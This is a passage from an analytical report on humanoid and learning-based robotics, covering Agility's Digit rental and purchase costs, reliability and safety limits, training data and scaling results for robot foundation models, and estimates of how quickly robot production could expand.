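Agility Robotics had to publish its own cost model before it went public in November 2026. Its customers are mainly warehouses and factories that use its robot, Digit, to carry totes. According to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, a customer can rent the newest version, Digit v5, for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or buy one for about $200,000. A buyer also pays $20,000 for deployment and around $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

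Over five years, renting costs $535,000 and buying costs $400,000. Renting is cheaper for a customer who keeps the robot for less than about three years, if the contract lets the customer end the rental then and a purchased robot would have no resale value. With a rental, Agility bears the risk that a better robot comes along, but the customer bears the risk of not having enough work for Digit, because the monthly rent doesn't depend on how many hours it runs.

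| Hours worked a week | Rented | Bought | Rented, half of human output | Bought, half of human output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $51 | $38 | $103 | $77 |
| 80 | $26 | $19 | $51 | $38 |
| 120 | $17 | $13 | $34 | $26 |

These are costs per useful hour over five years, excluding electricity and the customer's own supervisors. Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, calculates that if Digit works as fast as that person, it becomes cheaper at about 68 hours a week when rented and about 50 when bought. At half of human output, only a robot that the customer buys and runs for 120 hours a week costs less than the worker.

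Rojas also notes that Agility has not published how many totes an hour Digit moves for its customers. The 66 an hour it moved at the trade fair isn't enough to compare it with a person, because a person's rate depends on how heavy the totes are and how far they have to be carried.

Agility told investors that a customer could recover its upfront cost in about 1.1 years. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), a Chinese analysis, points out that this counts only the robot's $200,000 price and assumes it works 120 hours a week. With the deployment fee and yearly charges included, payback takes about 1.4 years. If the robot produces half as much as a human, payback takes 3.7 years, which leaves little of its five-year life to make a profit.

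The deployment fee is small compared with the cost of integrating factory arms. At $20,000, it is a tenth of the robot's price and much less than the roughly $100,000 of other costs in a 2014 welding system. This supports the idea that a robot with legs and arms needs fewer changes to a building. But the fee may not cover everything the customer spends, and Agility, which lost $140 million on its operations in 2025, has a reason to keep it low while it looks for customers.

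### Can a robot work 120 hours a week?

A 120-hour week means 20 hours a day for six days. The battery in an upgraded Digit lasts up to four hours, according to MHL News' *Humanoid Warehouse Robot*. McKinsey gives two to four hours for most humanoids and Roland Berger gives two to eight. A robot that runs for four hours at a time can still work 20 hours a day if it recharges in 48 minutes.

Agility is aiming for its Digit v5 robot to work more than 20 hours a day, using a new battery and rapid charging (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). Roland Berger warns that charging in 30 to 60 minutes wears batteries out sooner, so extra maintenance offsets some of the gain from longer hours. Swapping batteries avoids the wait, but the customer has to buy spares.

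Long hours also wear out a robot's hands. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in high-volume work. If a pair costs $4,000 and the robot works 4,000 hours a year, yearly replacement adds $1 an hour, or $2 per useful hour if the robot produces half as much as a person. Digit has simpler grippers that can handle totes but would not pick up a loose screw.

### What the pilots have disclosed

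Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites over nearly three years, about as many hours as 32 full-time employees work in one year. Agility's revenue was $1.8 million in 2025 and $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). At $8,500 a month per robot, the 2026 revenue would cover the rent on three or four robots for those six months. Existing customers have an older model and may pay a different price, but the number of robots earning money must be very small.

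The logistics company GXO, which runs warehouses for other firms, began a pilot with Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental agreement in June 2024. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes from mobile robots to conveyors at GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia. At the trade-fair rate, one robot could move that many in about 1,500 hours, or nine months of single shifts. The real total may be well above 100,000, since that figure is a milestone.

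GXO has ordered more Digit robots and plans to use them at two further US sites in 2027 (EconoTimes, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*, 2026). It also has an agreement to rent up to 1,000 humanoids over four years from Apptronik, a rival of Agility, if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). A repeat order from a customer with almost three years of experience is better evidence than a demonstration, but adding two sites is a cautious expansion. Agility's largest order, 1,000 robots for $300 million, comes from a business with ties to the company and depends on Agility meeting milestones.

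Figure's humanoids worked more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and moved over 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about 72 an hour. BMW has said it will deploy Figure's next model. The Chinese company Robotera raised its robots' speed in a logistics centre from about 100 items an hour to 1,200, the speed of a skilled worker. The increase took half a year of adjustments, and Huxiu notes that nobody has published what the engineers' time cost.

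Huxiu could not find any project that had published all four of these figures: the robot's price, its useful hours, how often people had to step in, and how much the customer saved. A buyer can calculate what Digit costs if it works as planned, but can't check the result against a customer's accounts.

AGIBOT has proposed a helpful measure, which multiplies the number of active robots by the hours each works without human control and by its output relative to a person's. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, thinks most deployments run into trouble with the hours, because the time a robot spends switched on can include resets, overheating and help from operators. Ten robots that each run for 20 hours a day log 200 hours, but if an operator is in control for a quarter of that time and the robots work half as fast as a person, they provide 75 useful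 hours.

Many of the humanoid robots counted in sales statistics do no work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that at most a few thousand were doing any work, according to Nexithon Technologies.

### Why they still work behind barriers

Factories usually fence off robot arms because the arms are heavy, move fast and may not detect a person in the way. Safety rules don't always require a fence, but the factory has to show that people are safe, and a fence is often the simplest way to do that. Light arms such as the UR5 can work without one because they move gently enough to limit the harm from a collision.

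Two-legged robots pose a different danger because they need power to stay upright. If something goes wrong with an arm bolted to the floor, a safety system can cut the power and brakes will hold the arm still. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot makes it fall over, possibly onto the person the system is meant to protect. Agility has therefore given Digit a stop function that keeps the motors on while the robot slows down, then cuts the power.

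McKinsey says the main safety standards, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, focus on robot arms rather than humanoids that move among people. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that robots that must keep their balance do not yet have their own standard. A committee is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, which will deal with falls and predictable behaviour. In July 2025 Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, expected it within four years.

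Until then, most customers keep humanoids apart from people. At a factory run by the parts maker Schaeffler, Digit has worked behind a plexiglass barrier, carrying 25-pound baskets from a press to a conveyor in two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that coming versions would be able to work alongside people (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). A customer that wants robots to do so before the standard exists will need other evidence that they are safe.

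A fence and all the other safety equipment together make up at most 15% of the cost of a typical system. For a humanoid, the bigger drawback of a fence is lost working time. When the press stops, a person can help at the next station, but Digit has to wait behind its barrier.

### When a specialised machine is better

Edwards reports that the best humanoid demonstrations sort about 1,000 parcels an hour in controlled conditions, while dedicated parcel-sorting robots handle between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. His company sells the dedicated robots, so he has an interest in the comparison. Robotera's 1,200 items an hour is a little above his figure for humanoids but below the rate of the slowest dedicated sorters.

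Edwards argues that an expensive humanoid pays off only if it works around the clock, and that a firm with that much work would do better to buy a specialised machine. This argument is strong for a large parcel depot but weaker for a place with many small jobs.

Suppose a dedicated sorting machine handles 2,000 parcels an hour and costs a total of $60,000 a year. The humanoid from the earlier example costs about $38,000 a year and sorts 1,000 an hour. If both work 4,000 hours a year, the sorter costs 0.75 cents a parcel and the humanoid 0.95 cents. At a depot with only a million parcels a year, the sorter runs for 500 hours and costs 6 cents a parcel. The humanoid needs 1,000 hours for the same parcels. If it spends its other 3,000 hours on useful work elsewhere in the building, the parcels account for a quarter of its cost, and each still costs about 0.95 cents.

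Roland Berger's example of this flexibility is a robot that loads a machine during one shift and moves to the logistics area for the next. The firm expects humanoids to add value first in tasks such as kitting, or collecting the parts a worker needs to assemble a product. It expects further gains from handling cables and hoses, which bend too unpredictably for most conventional robots. It says wheeled vehicles already do much of the simpler work, such as moving boxes, and that companies often try humanoids on these tasks to learn about the technology and collect training data. A company may therefore continue a pilot that moves totes even if it saves no money.

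Flexibility also adds an integration cost, because engineers have to prepare the robot for each job. Suppose the depot's humanoid does four jobs, and each takes two engineers six months to set up, as long as Robotera's adjustments took. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, the engineering costs $600,000, or $200,000 a year over the robot's three-year life. With a quarter of the robot's total cost assigned to parcels, each parcel then costs 6 cents to sort, the same as with the dedicated sorter. A company with 100 humanoids doing the same four jobs could spread the engineering cost across them, which would bring the cost back to about 1 cent a parcel.

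## How learning changes what a robot costs and can do

In the parcel-depot example, engineers spent $150,000 preparing the humanoid for each of its four jobs, and a fifth job would cost about the same. Learning-based robotics, which trains a model on data instead of programming each motion by hand, replaces most of that repeated cost with one large cost that many users share. It also lets robots attempt work that nobody has managed to program well, such as folding clothes they haven't seen before.

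### When learning is cheaper than programming

Suppose it costs h to program one task by hand. Then n different tasks cost

hand programming = h × n

A trained model has a shared cost S, for data, computing and research, and a smaller cost t for adapting it to each task:

learning = S + t × n

Learning is cheaper once n exceeds S ÷ (h − t).

Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that trains models for other companies' robots, gives a rough idea of S and t. In October, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was trying to raise at least $1 billion, so $1 billion is a reasonable guess for S. Its customers record demonstrations of a task, adapt the model on Physical Intelligence's computers, test it on their own robots, and then record more demonstrations of whatever went wrong. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models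 for Every Robot* (2026), a company called Almond spent four days on this before its robot could remove the rough edges from small parts. Two engineers earning $150,000 a year each cost about $5,000 for four days, and allowing another $5,000 for demonstrations and computing gives a t of $10,000.

| Shared cost | Programming one task by hand | Adapting the model to one task | Tasks needed before learning is cheaper |
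|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $150,000 | $10,000 | about 7,100 |
| $5 billion | $150,000 | $10,000 | about 35,700 |
| $1 billion | $150,000 | $100,000 | 20,000 |
| $1 billion | $30,000 | $10,000 | 50,000 |

An industry could easily have 7,100 different tasks, though no single depot does. Factories install about 600,000 industrial robots a year, so the total would reach 7,100 within a year if little more than 1% of those robots needed a task that nobody had programmed before. The formula counts different tasks rather than robots because a carmaker can copy one welding program to a hundred identical arms for very little money. That is why hand programming has worked well in car plants and badly in places with many small jobs.

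The third row may be closer to the truth than the first, since Almond had a working robot after four days, but perhaps not one that a factory could rely on. The last row accounts for language models making hand programming cheaper too, as when Claude wrote the programs for Anthropic's robot dog. The shared cost also recurs, since Physical Intelligence has released a new main model roughly every six months since October 2024, and each one makes the last less valuable.

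At $10,000 a job, preparing the depot's humanoid for four jobs costs $40,000 instead of $600,000. Each parcel then costs about 1.3 cents to sort instead of 6 cents, not counting any fee for using the model.

### From camera images to motor commands

A robot foundation model is a large trained model that people can adapt to many tasks, and often to several kinds of robot. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes one that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its inputs are images from several cameras, the current position of each joint, and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen".

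A planning model first turns the instruction into a smaller step, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can then draw what the cameras should see once the door is open. The picture shows details that the words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.

Most of the main model is Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that Google trained on images and text and released for others to use. It converts the camera images and the instruction into numbers that represent what is in view and what the robot should do. The action expert, a smaller component with 860 million parameters, uses those numbers to produce an action chunk, which is a short sequence of motor commands. The robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before it takes new images and computes another. If the fridge door sticks, the new images show that it is still closed,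 and the robot can try something else in the next chunk.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a motion over several passes. Predicting the average motion is simpler, but it fails when there are several good motions. If half the people in the recordings reached round the left of a cup and half round the right, the average motion would hit the cup.

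Training adjusts the parameters to maximise

average of log π(next actions | recent observations, instruction and context)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the actions in a recording. In other words, the recorded actions should become as likely as possible, given what the robot saw and what someone had told it to do.

Some newer models also predict what the cameras will see next. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues that a model without this ability can react to a scene but cannot predict the effects of its own movements. Its example of the newer type is Nvidia's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters and generates future camera views together with actions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, built on one already trained on video, images and sound. In September, the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest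 success rate on RoboLab-120, a leaderboard that Nvidia hosts, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model.

### Where the training data comes from

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable stock of recorded robot movements existed. The obvious way to make one is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while a computer records the camera images and the commands. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. Operators also work slowly, which Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, attributes to delays, poor views and operators' inability to feel what the robot is touching.

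Generalist, a start-up whose founders came from Google DeepMind, mostly avoids teleoperation. It gave people wearable devices that record how they handle objects, and collected more than 500,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and other workplaces. Its model, GEN-1, learned from these recordings before it had any robot data, and then needed about one hour of it for each task. Even if Generalist had paid everyone $30 an hour, the recordings would have cost about $15 million in wages, which is small compared with the $1 billion that Physical Intelligence wants to raise.

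In September 2026, the US robot maker Figure tested how much its recordings of human behaviour help humanoids work in unfamiliar places. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the recordings. Even with the recordings, the robots failed too often to be much use to a household yet.

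Simulation is cheaper still, because a thousand simulated robots can practise at once and break nothing. But simulators are least accurate about friction and soft materials, which matter when handling clothes or food. So far, simulation has been more useful for designing robots than for training them. Amazon's engineers tried dozens of virtual prototypes of Blue Jay, according to *Amazon Blue Jay Robot*. Generalist used no simulated data to train its models.

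A robot trained by imitation can usually work only about as fast as its teachers. With reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself, software or a person scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that a few hours of this practice could speed up precise tasks. GEN-1, which also learned from its own attempts, folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models.

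Practice of this kind used to produce a specialist model for each task, which raises the cost per task. Physical Intelligence avoided this with π0.7, a single general model trained on recordings of the specialists at work. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the general model matched the specialists' success rates at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and was sometimes faster.

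Training on a mix of expert and beginner recordings would normally produce a mediocre model. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. These labels let the model learn from bad attempts while distinguishing them from good ones. When the robot is working, its software prompts the model for a fast, mistake-free attempt of quality 5. Physical Intelligence credits the results more to this training recipe than to the model's design, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

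Robots already at work are another source of training data. By January 2025 Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots, had trained a model on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of work in US warehouses. Customers pay for those hours, so the data costs the company very little. A firm with many robots at work could gain an advantage that newcomers would struggle to match.

### How performance grows with data

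Generalist tested whether more data improves a robot model by a predictable amount. It trained copies of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of data, up to 270,000 hours, and then gave each copy the same further training on 16 sets of tasks. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports that the error in predicting the next action followed a power law:

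L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error, D is the amount of general training data, and D_c and α are constants for a given set of tasks. The formula has the same shape as Wright's law, so each doubling of the data cuts the error by a fixed percentage. With an α of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, a doubling cuts the error by 7%, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

Larger models also benefited more from extra data. Those with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 7 billion kept improving. Generalist concluded that the quality and variety of data matter more than the amount, but its evidence for this is weaker, because the error on dexterous tasks differed by less than 5% between the best and worst of the eight datasets it compared.

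Generalist also tested the models on real robots, because a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes the job. The evaluators weren't told which model was running. Success rates rose with the amount of general training, but the highest rates, up to 99%, still took more than 550 hours of recordings of those tasks. Five months later, GEN-1 reached 99% on three tasks with about one hour of robot data for each.

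| Task | Model without general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The jump from the first column to the second is good evidence that general training helps. The jump from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to attribute, because Generalist also added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

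In August 2026 Generalist reduced the data needed per task much further. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. Five minutes of demonstrations and a very small amount of training raised the success rate to 83%. The training changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests the model already had most of what it needed for these tasks.

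Getting a robot to attempt a new task has become very cheap. Raising its success rate from 83% to the 99.9% that a factory might want could still take weeks of recordings and tests, and the expense of that work determines whether the cost per task, t, is closer to $10,000 or $100,000.

Physical Intelligence has better evidence on whether a model can use one robot's experience on another. Its model π0.7 folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data contained no laundry folding with those arms. It succeeded as often as expert operators who averaged 375 hours of practice steering robots but were also folding laundry with those arms for the first time. That is impressive, but an employer would compare the robot with someone who folds laundry every day.

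The same model only partly succeeded in cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, an appliance that rarely appeared in its training data. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence then trained the planning model on those spoken instructions, after which the robot could do the task by itself. In principle, a supervisor could teach a robot this way by explaining the job, without knowing how to program or steer the robot.

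Scores on public benchmarks are lower. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists a score of 20.5% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark for π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model from April 2025, and 30.8% for a version that Multiverse Computing made 60% smaller. These scores can't be compared directly with Generalist's because the tasks differ. But success rates near 99% come from tasks that a company has chosen and trained for, so they aren't a reliable guide to how a newly unpacked robot will perform.

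### Why 99% is often too low

A long job fails if any step fails and the robot does not recover. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a robot completes a 100-step job without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
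| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of per-step reliability lets a robot do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. Correcting errors helps as much as avoiding them. A robot that makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and corrects nine out of ten errors effectively works at 99.9%. Generalist reports that GEN-1 often recovers in ways nobody demonstrated, for example by setting a slipping washer down and picking it up again. The company also warns that improvised actions can be a liability, because a customer may not want them.

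Time between failures depends on speed as well. At 12.1 seconds a box, a robot that folds without a pause makes nearly 300 an hour, and at 99% success it spoils about three. To get through an eight-hour shift with only one failure, it would need a success rate of about 99.96%. The arms are far more dependable. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for the GEN-1 project, gives an average of 100,000 hours between hardware failures. A spoiled box costs much less than a broken arm, but someone has to deal with it.

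Companies like to show long runs without a failure, but these need careful interpretation. Generalist filmed GEN-1 folding 200 boxes in a row. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has a 13% chance of folding 200 without a failure, so a company that filmed several runs would probably get a flawless one. Generalist's run of more than 1,800 packed blocks is much stronger evidence of reliability. At a 99% success rate, the chance of such a run is about one in 70 million, so the robot must be considerably more reliable at packing blocks than at an average task.

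Results from paying customers are scarcer. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its models. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff taking over when it got stuck. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for Weave's robots and a speed of 165 items an hour for Ultra's.

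If both percentages are shares of working time, Ultra's robot needs about 2 minutes of help an hour and Weave's needs about 5. At $30 an hour for the helper, this supervision costs $1.08 and $2.40 per robot-hour, already cheaper than the $3 in the earlier cost example. One person could in theory look after 27 of Ultra's robots, though several would sometimes get stuck at once. Neither company says how fast a person does the same work, which the formula for cost per useful hour also requires.

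Data from the workplace improved both systems. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's general training, remote staff intervened half as often, and the robot had 42% fewer sequences of repeated failed grasps. This supports the view that robots get better by working, as long as they start out good enough for a customer to keep them.

### Amazon's picking arms and FAR-1

Amazon has published more detailed records of learning in production. Its Robin arms lift parcels off a pile, and engineers trained a model on past attempts to predict which grip would hold. Huxiu's Chinese-language report *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* ("After a million robots, Amazon is still working on picking", 2026) gives a success rate of 93.73% with the model and 92.28% without it. That difference of 1.45 points means 19% fewer failures. Like the gains from the stowing robot's software and from DeepFleet,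 this improvement came without new hardware.

Picking loose products out of a crowded shelf is harder. Between January and March 2025, Vulcan picked 4,690 items in 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. About 19.4% of requests went to people instead because the software could not find a way to take the item out. If the robot attempted all the others, it completed about 73 of every 100 requests. Each request it passes on can send the whole shelf on an extra trip to a person, which also takes up the wheeled robots' time.

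These figures are nearly two years old, and Amazon has since turned to much larger models. Its FAR-1, announced in December 2026, has 62 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as π0.7. Amazon runs it on about 500 robots in production and plans a tenfold expansion in 2027. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that FAR-1 beat general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on some visual tasks in Amazon's evaluations. Recognising what is on a shelf is part of picking, but those tests don't show how many items an hour a robot running FAR-1 can pick or how often it drops one.

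Five hundred robots are about 0.05% of Amazon's fleet, but most of that fleet only carries things. According to Huxiu, Amazon has just a few thousand arms that grasp products or parcels, and it expected to more than double that number in 2026. An expansion to 5,000 robots would therefore put FAR-1 on a substantial share of the machines that could benefit from it.

A model of this size also adds to the hourly cost. At two bytes per parameter, FAR-1 needs 124 gigabytes of memory, so a robot needs either an expensive computer or a fast connection to a data centre. Some of Physical Intelligence's early customers had trouble with their connections. Multiverse's smaller version of π0.5 runs on a computer with 8 gigabytes, on which the original ran out of memory. If small models are good enough for most jobs, computing will add little to the hourly cost.

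### Whether control or hardware holds robots back

Binder argues that hardware is not the bottleneck for robots. If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only the control is missing. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. On this view, better AI would quickly make existing kinds of machine useful.

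Harding makes the opposite case in a Financial Times column. Each direction in which a robot's limb can move needs its own motor and gears, which add weight, use power and eventually break. A robot also has to judge how soft a piece of fruit is from how it looks, whereas a person can feel it by squeezing.

Binder and Harding can both be right, because they are answering different questions. Binder's examples show that machines can do skilled work, usually where sending a person would be dangerous or impossible and cost hardly mattered. Harding asks whether a machine can do it cheaply enough to cook dinner. A robot hand that wears out within a year may be capable of skilled work but still too expensive to use for cooking.

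Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that humanoids will not learn dexterity from videos of people, because a human hand has thousands of touch sensors and video doesn't record what they sense. GEN-1 is partial evidence against him, since it folds boxes and T-shirts with simple grippers. But Generalist says that operators who can't feel the object produce slower and clumsier recordings, and its people held or wore devices that let them feel what they were doing. Touch probably matters less for folding a box than for finding a key at the bottom of a bag.

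Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the main shortage is data. He has calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that a large language model learns from. Generalist's 500,000 hours of data equal 57 years. At the rate it was collecting data in late 2025, 10,000 hours a week, it would need almost 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years' worth.

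Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then learning from the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, does this. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 4,000 hours a year would record 100,000 years of experience in a little over two years. The gap may also be smaller than the comparison with reading suggests, because an hour of video from several cameras contains much more information than an hour of reading, and a robot that starts from a vision-language model doesn't have to learn what a fridge is.

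In the earlier cost example, raising a robot's output to human level saved more than getting the robot for free. Much of the shortfall in output comes from hesitation, failed grasps and calls for help, which better control can reduce without a new body. For handling boxes, parcels and machine parts, control is therefore a more urgent problem than the hardware. Once robots work at human speed all day, worn-out hands and batteries will account for more of the remaining cost.

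Homes and care need progress on both. *'I do want a robot to lift my dad'* (Shao, 2026) reports that Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics wants a robot that can help his 85-year-old father into bed. The robot must be strong enough to hold a person and gentle enough not to bruise him, and even one drop in a hundred lifts would be too many. Agility's Jonathan Hurst said at the same event that robots doing household chores are 20 to 30 years away. He sells warehouse robots, so he has little to gain from promising home ones. His estimate still looks rather long given Figure's 56% result in unfamiliar homes, unless it includes the years needed to build a robot that people trust alone with a relative. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in October that researchers named data and reliability as the main hurdles for humanoids.

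### What robots take from language models

Robots benefit from progress in language models in several ways, most directly when developers reuse a language model inside a robot model. Google's Gemma 3, for example, supplies four fifths of the parameters in Physical Intelligence's π0.7. Google paid for the original training, so Physical Intelligence did not have to. Humanoid makers save money in a similar way by using parts that carmakers already buy in bulk, but copying a model costs almost nothing.

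Knowledge that a vision-language model gains from images and text also carries over to the robot. When Physical Intelligence searched its training data for anything like the air-fryer task, it found only two of its own recordings, both of a robot closing an air fryer, and some examples in a public dataset. It thinks the rest of what the robot knew probably came from the vision-language model's training.

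Language models can also direct a robot by choosing its next step while a faster model moves the arm. Binder notes that language models already run robot arms and fly drones. They are suited to planning because working out how to clear a table can take a second or two, whereas GEN-1.5 sends motor commands a hundred times a second.

Robotics has also borrowed methods from language models. Generalist likens GEN-1.5, which can learn from one demonstration, to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could learn a task from one written example and then averaged about 45% across a range of tests. The same firms increasingly work in both fields. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese language-model companies, are now developing models for robots in competition with Google DeepMind.

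This makes it harder to separate robots from language models as drivers of economic change. An investor who expects robots to transform the economy usually also assumes, perhaps without saying so, that software AI will keep improving.

This dependence on language models may not last, however. Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on recordings of physical work, on the theory that text and pictures cannot teach a robot to handle objects. If that approach prevails, better language models would still help robots plan and help their programmers work faster, but they would do less to improve how robots handle objects. The cost of robot skills would then depend mainly on how quickly companies can record people and machines at work.

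## How fast robots could multiply once they can do the work

If companies do collect enough data, and robots learn to do factory and construction work as well as people, the robots could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations needed to make them. Each new robot would help build the next ones, so output would no longer depend on the number of people available to work.

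Today a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. According to Binder, this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, their owners would have good reason to reinvest far more. How fast the economy then grows depends heavily on the doubling time. Something that doubles every year is about 1,000 times as large after ten years, while an economy that grows by 3% a year is only a third larger.

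### Converting car factories

Todd's estimate, the simplest, is based on weight. The world produces about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kg in total at 1,500 kg each. If converted car plants produced half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years once robots can truly replace workers, since car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years in the Second World War.

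But weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, looked at floor space and parts instead. A car plant makes about 0.1 cars per square foot a year. They estimate that a humanoid factory would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, based on 60% of Agility's target for its factory. At those rates, the floor space that now produces 90 million cars a year would produce about 80 million robots, a tenth of Todd's total.

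Parts would run out much sooner. The typical humanoid in the report needs six planetary reducers, a kind of joint gear. The world makes about 3 million of sufficient precision a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids. Todd's 840 million robots would need 5 billion, roughly 1,700 times current output. Suppliers can expand fairly easily because reducers, unlike chips, don't need clean rooms. But even with a sudden jump in demand, Denain and Rivière expect output to grow only 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

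A reader of Todd's essay objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because a car plant relies on several layers of suppliers and stops when one part is missing. The reader also thought machines as precise as humanoids would take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production. That estimate looks too pessimistic now that Unitree builds thousands of humanoids a year for about $9,000 each, but the objection about suppliers is sound.

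If car plants are unsuitable, the industry has to grow from its own small base. In January 2025, Todd estimated production at perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. At that level, output would have to double every year for 17 years to reach a billion a year. Makers shipped 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 64,000, so about 14 doublings remain. US tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, and at that pace the remaining growth would still take six and a half years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones.

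Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if demand for robots suddenly soared at the end of 2027. They think makers could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, about 1% of Todd's figure. They assumed that ordinary managers and workers would run the expansion, and mostly left out robots that build robots. So their estimate is a guide to the first few years, before there are enough capable robots to speed up their own production.

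### A boost from people, then yearly doublings

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's analysis for Forethought starts with a stage before robots can do the work. In this stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and telling them what to do next. Workers become about twice as productive, firms become about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs. Together, these changes increase physical output 12-fold, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They suggest this increase could happen within a few years.

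Two of those factors look too high. The threefold gain assumes that AI brings average firms up to the level of the best. Binder's series of technical posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses official US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the differences between plants come from things AI could fix, such as poor management, so the gain would be less than 20%. Doubling the number of manual workers would raise output by only about 50%, using Epoch AI's elasticity of 0.6, because the workers would have to share the existing machines.

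With these changes, output would be 2 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 3.6 times today's level. That is still as much as an economy would grow in 43 years at 3% a year.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and Forethought estimates that their number could double about once a year. It reaches this figure in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

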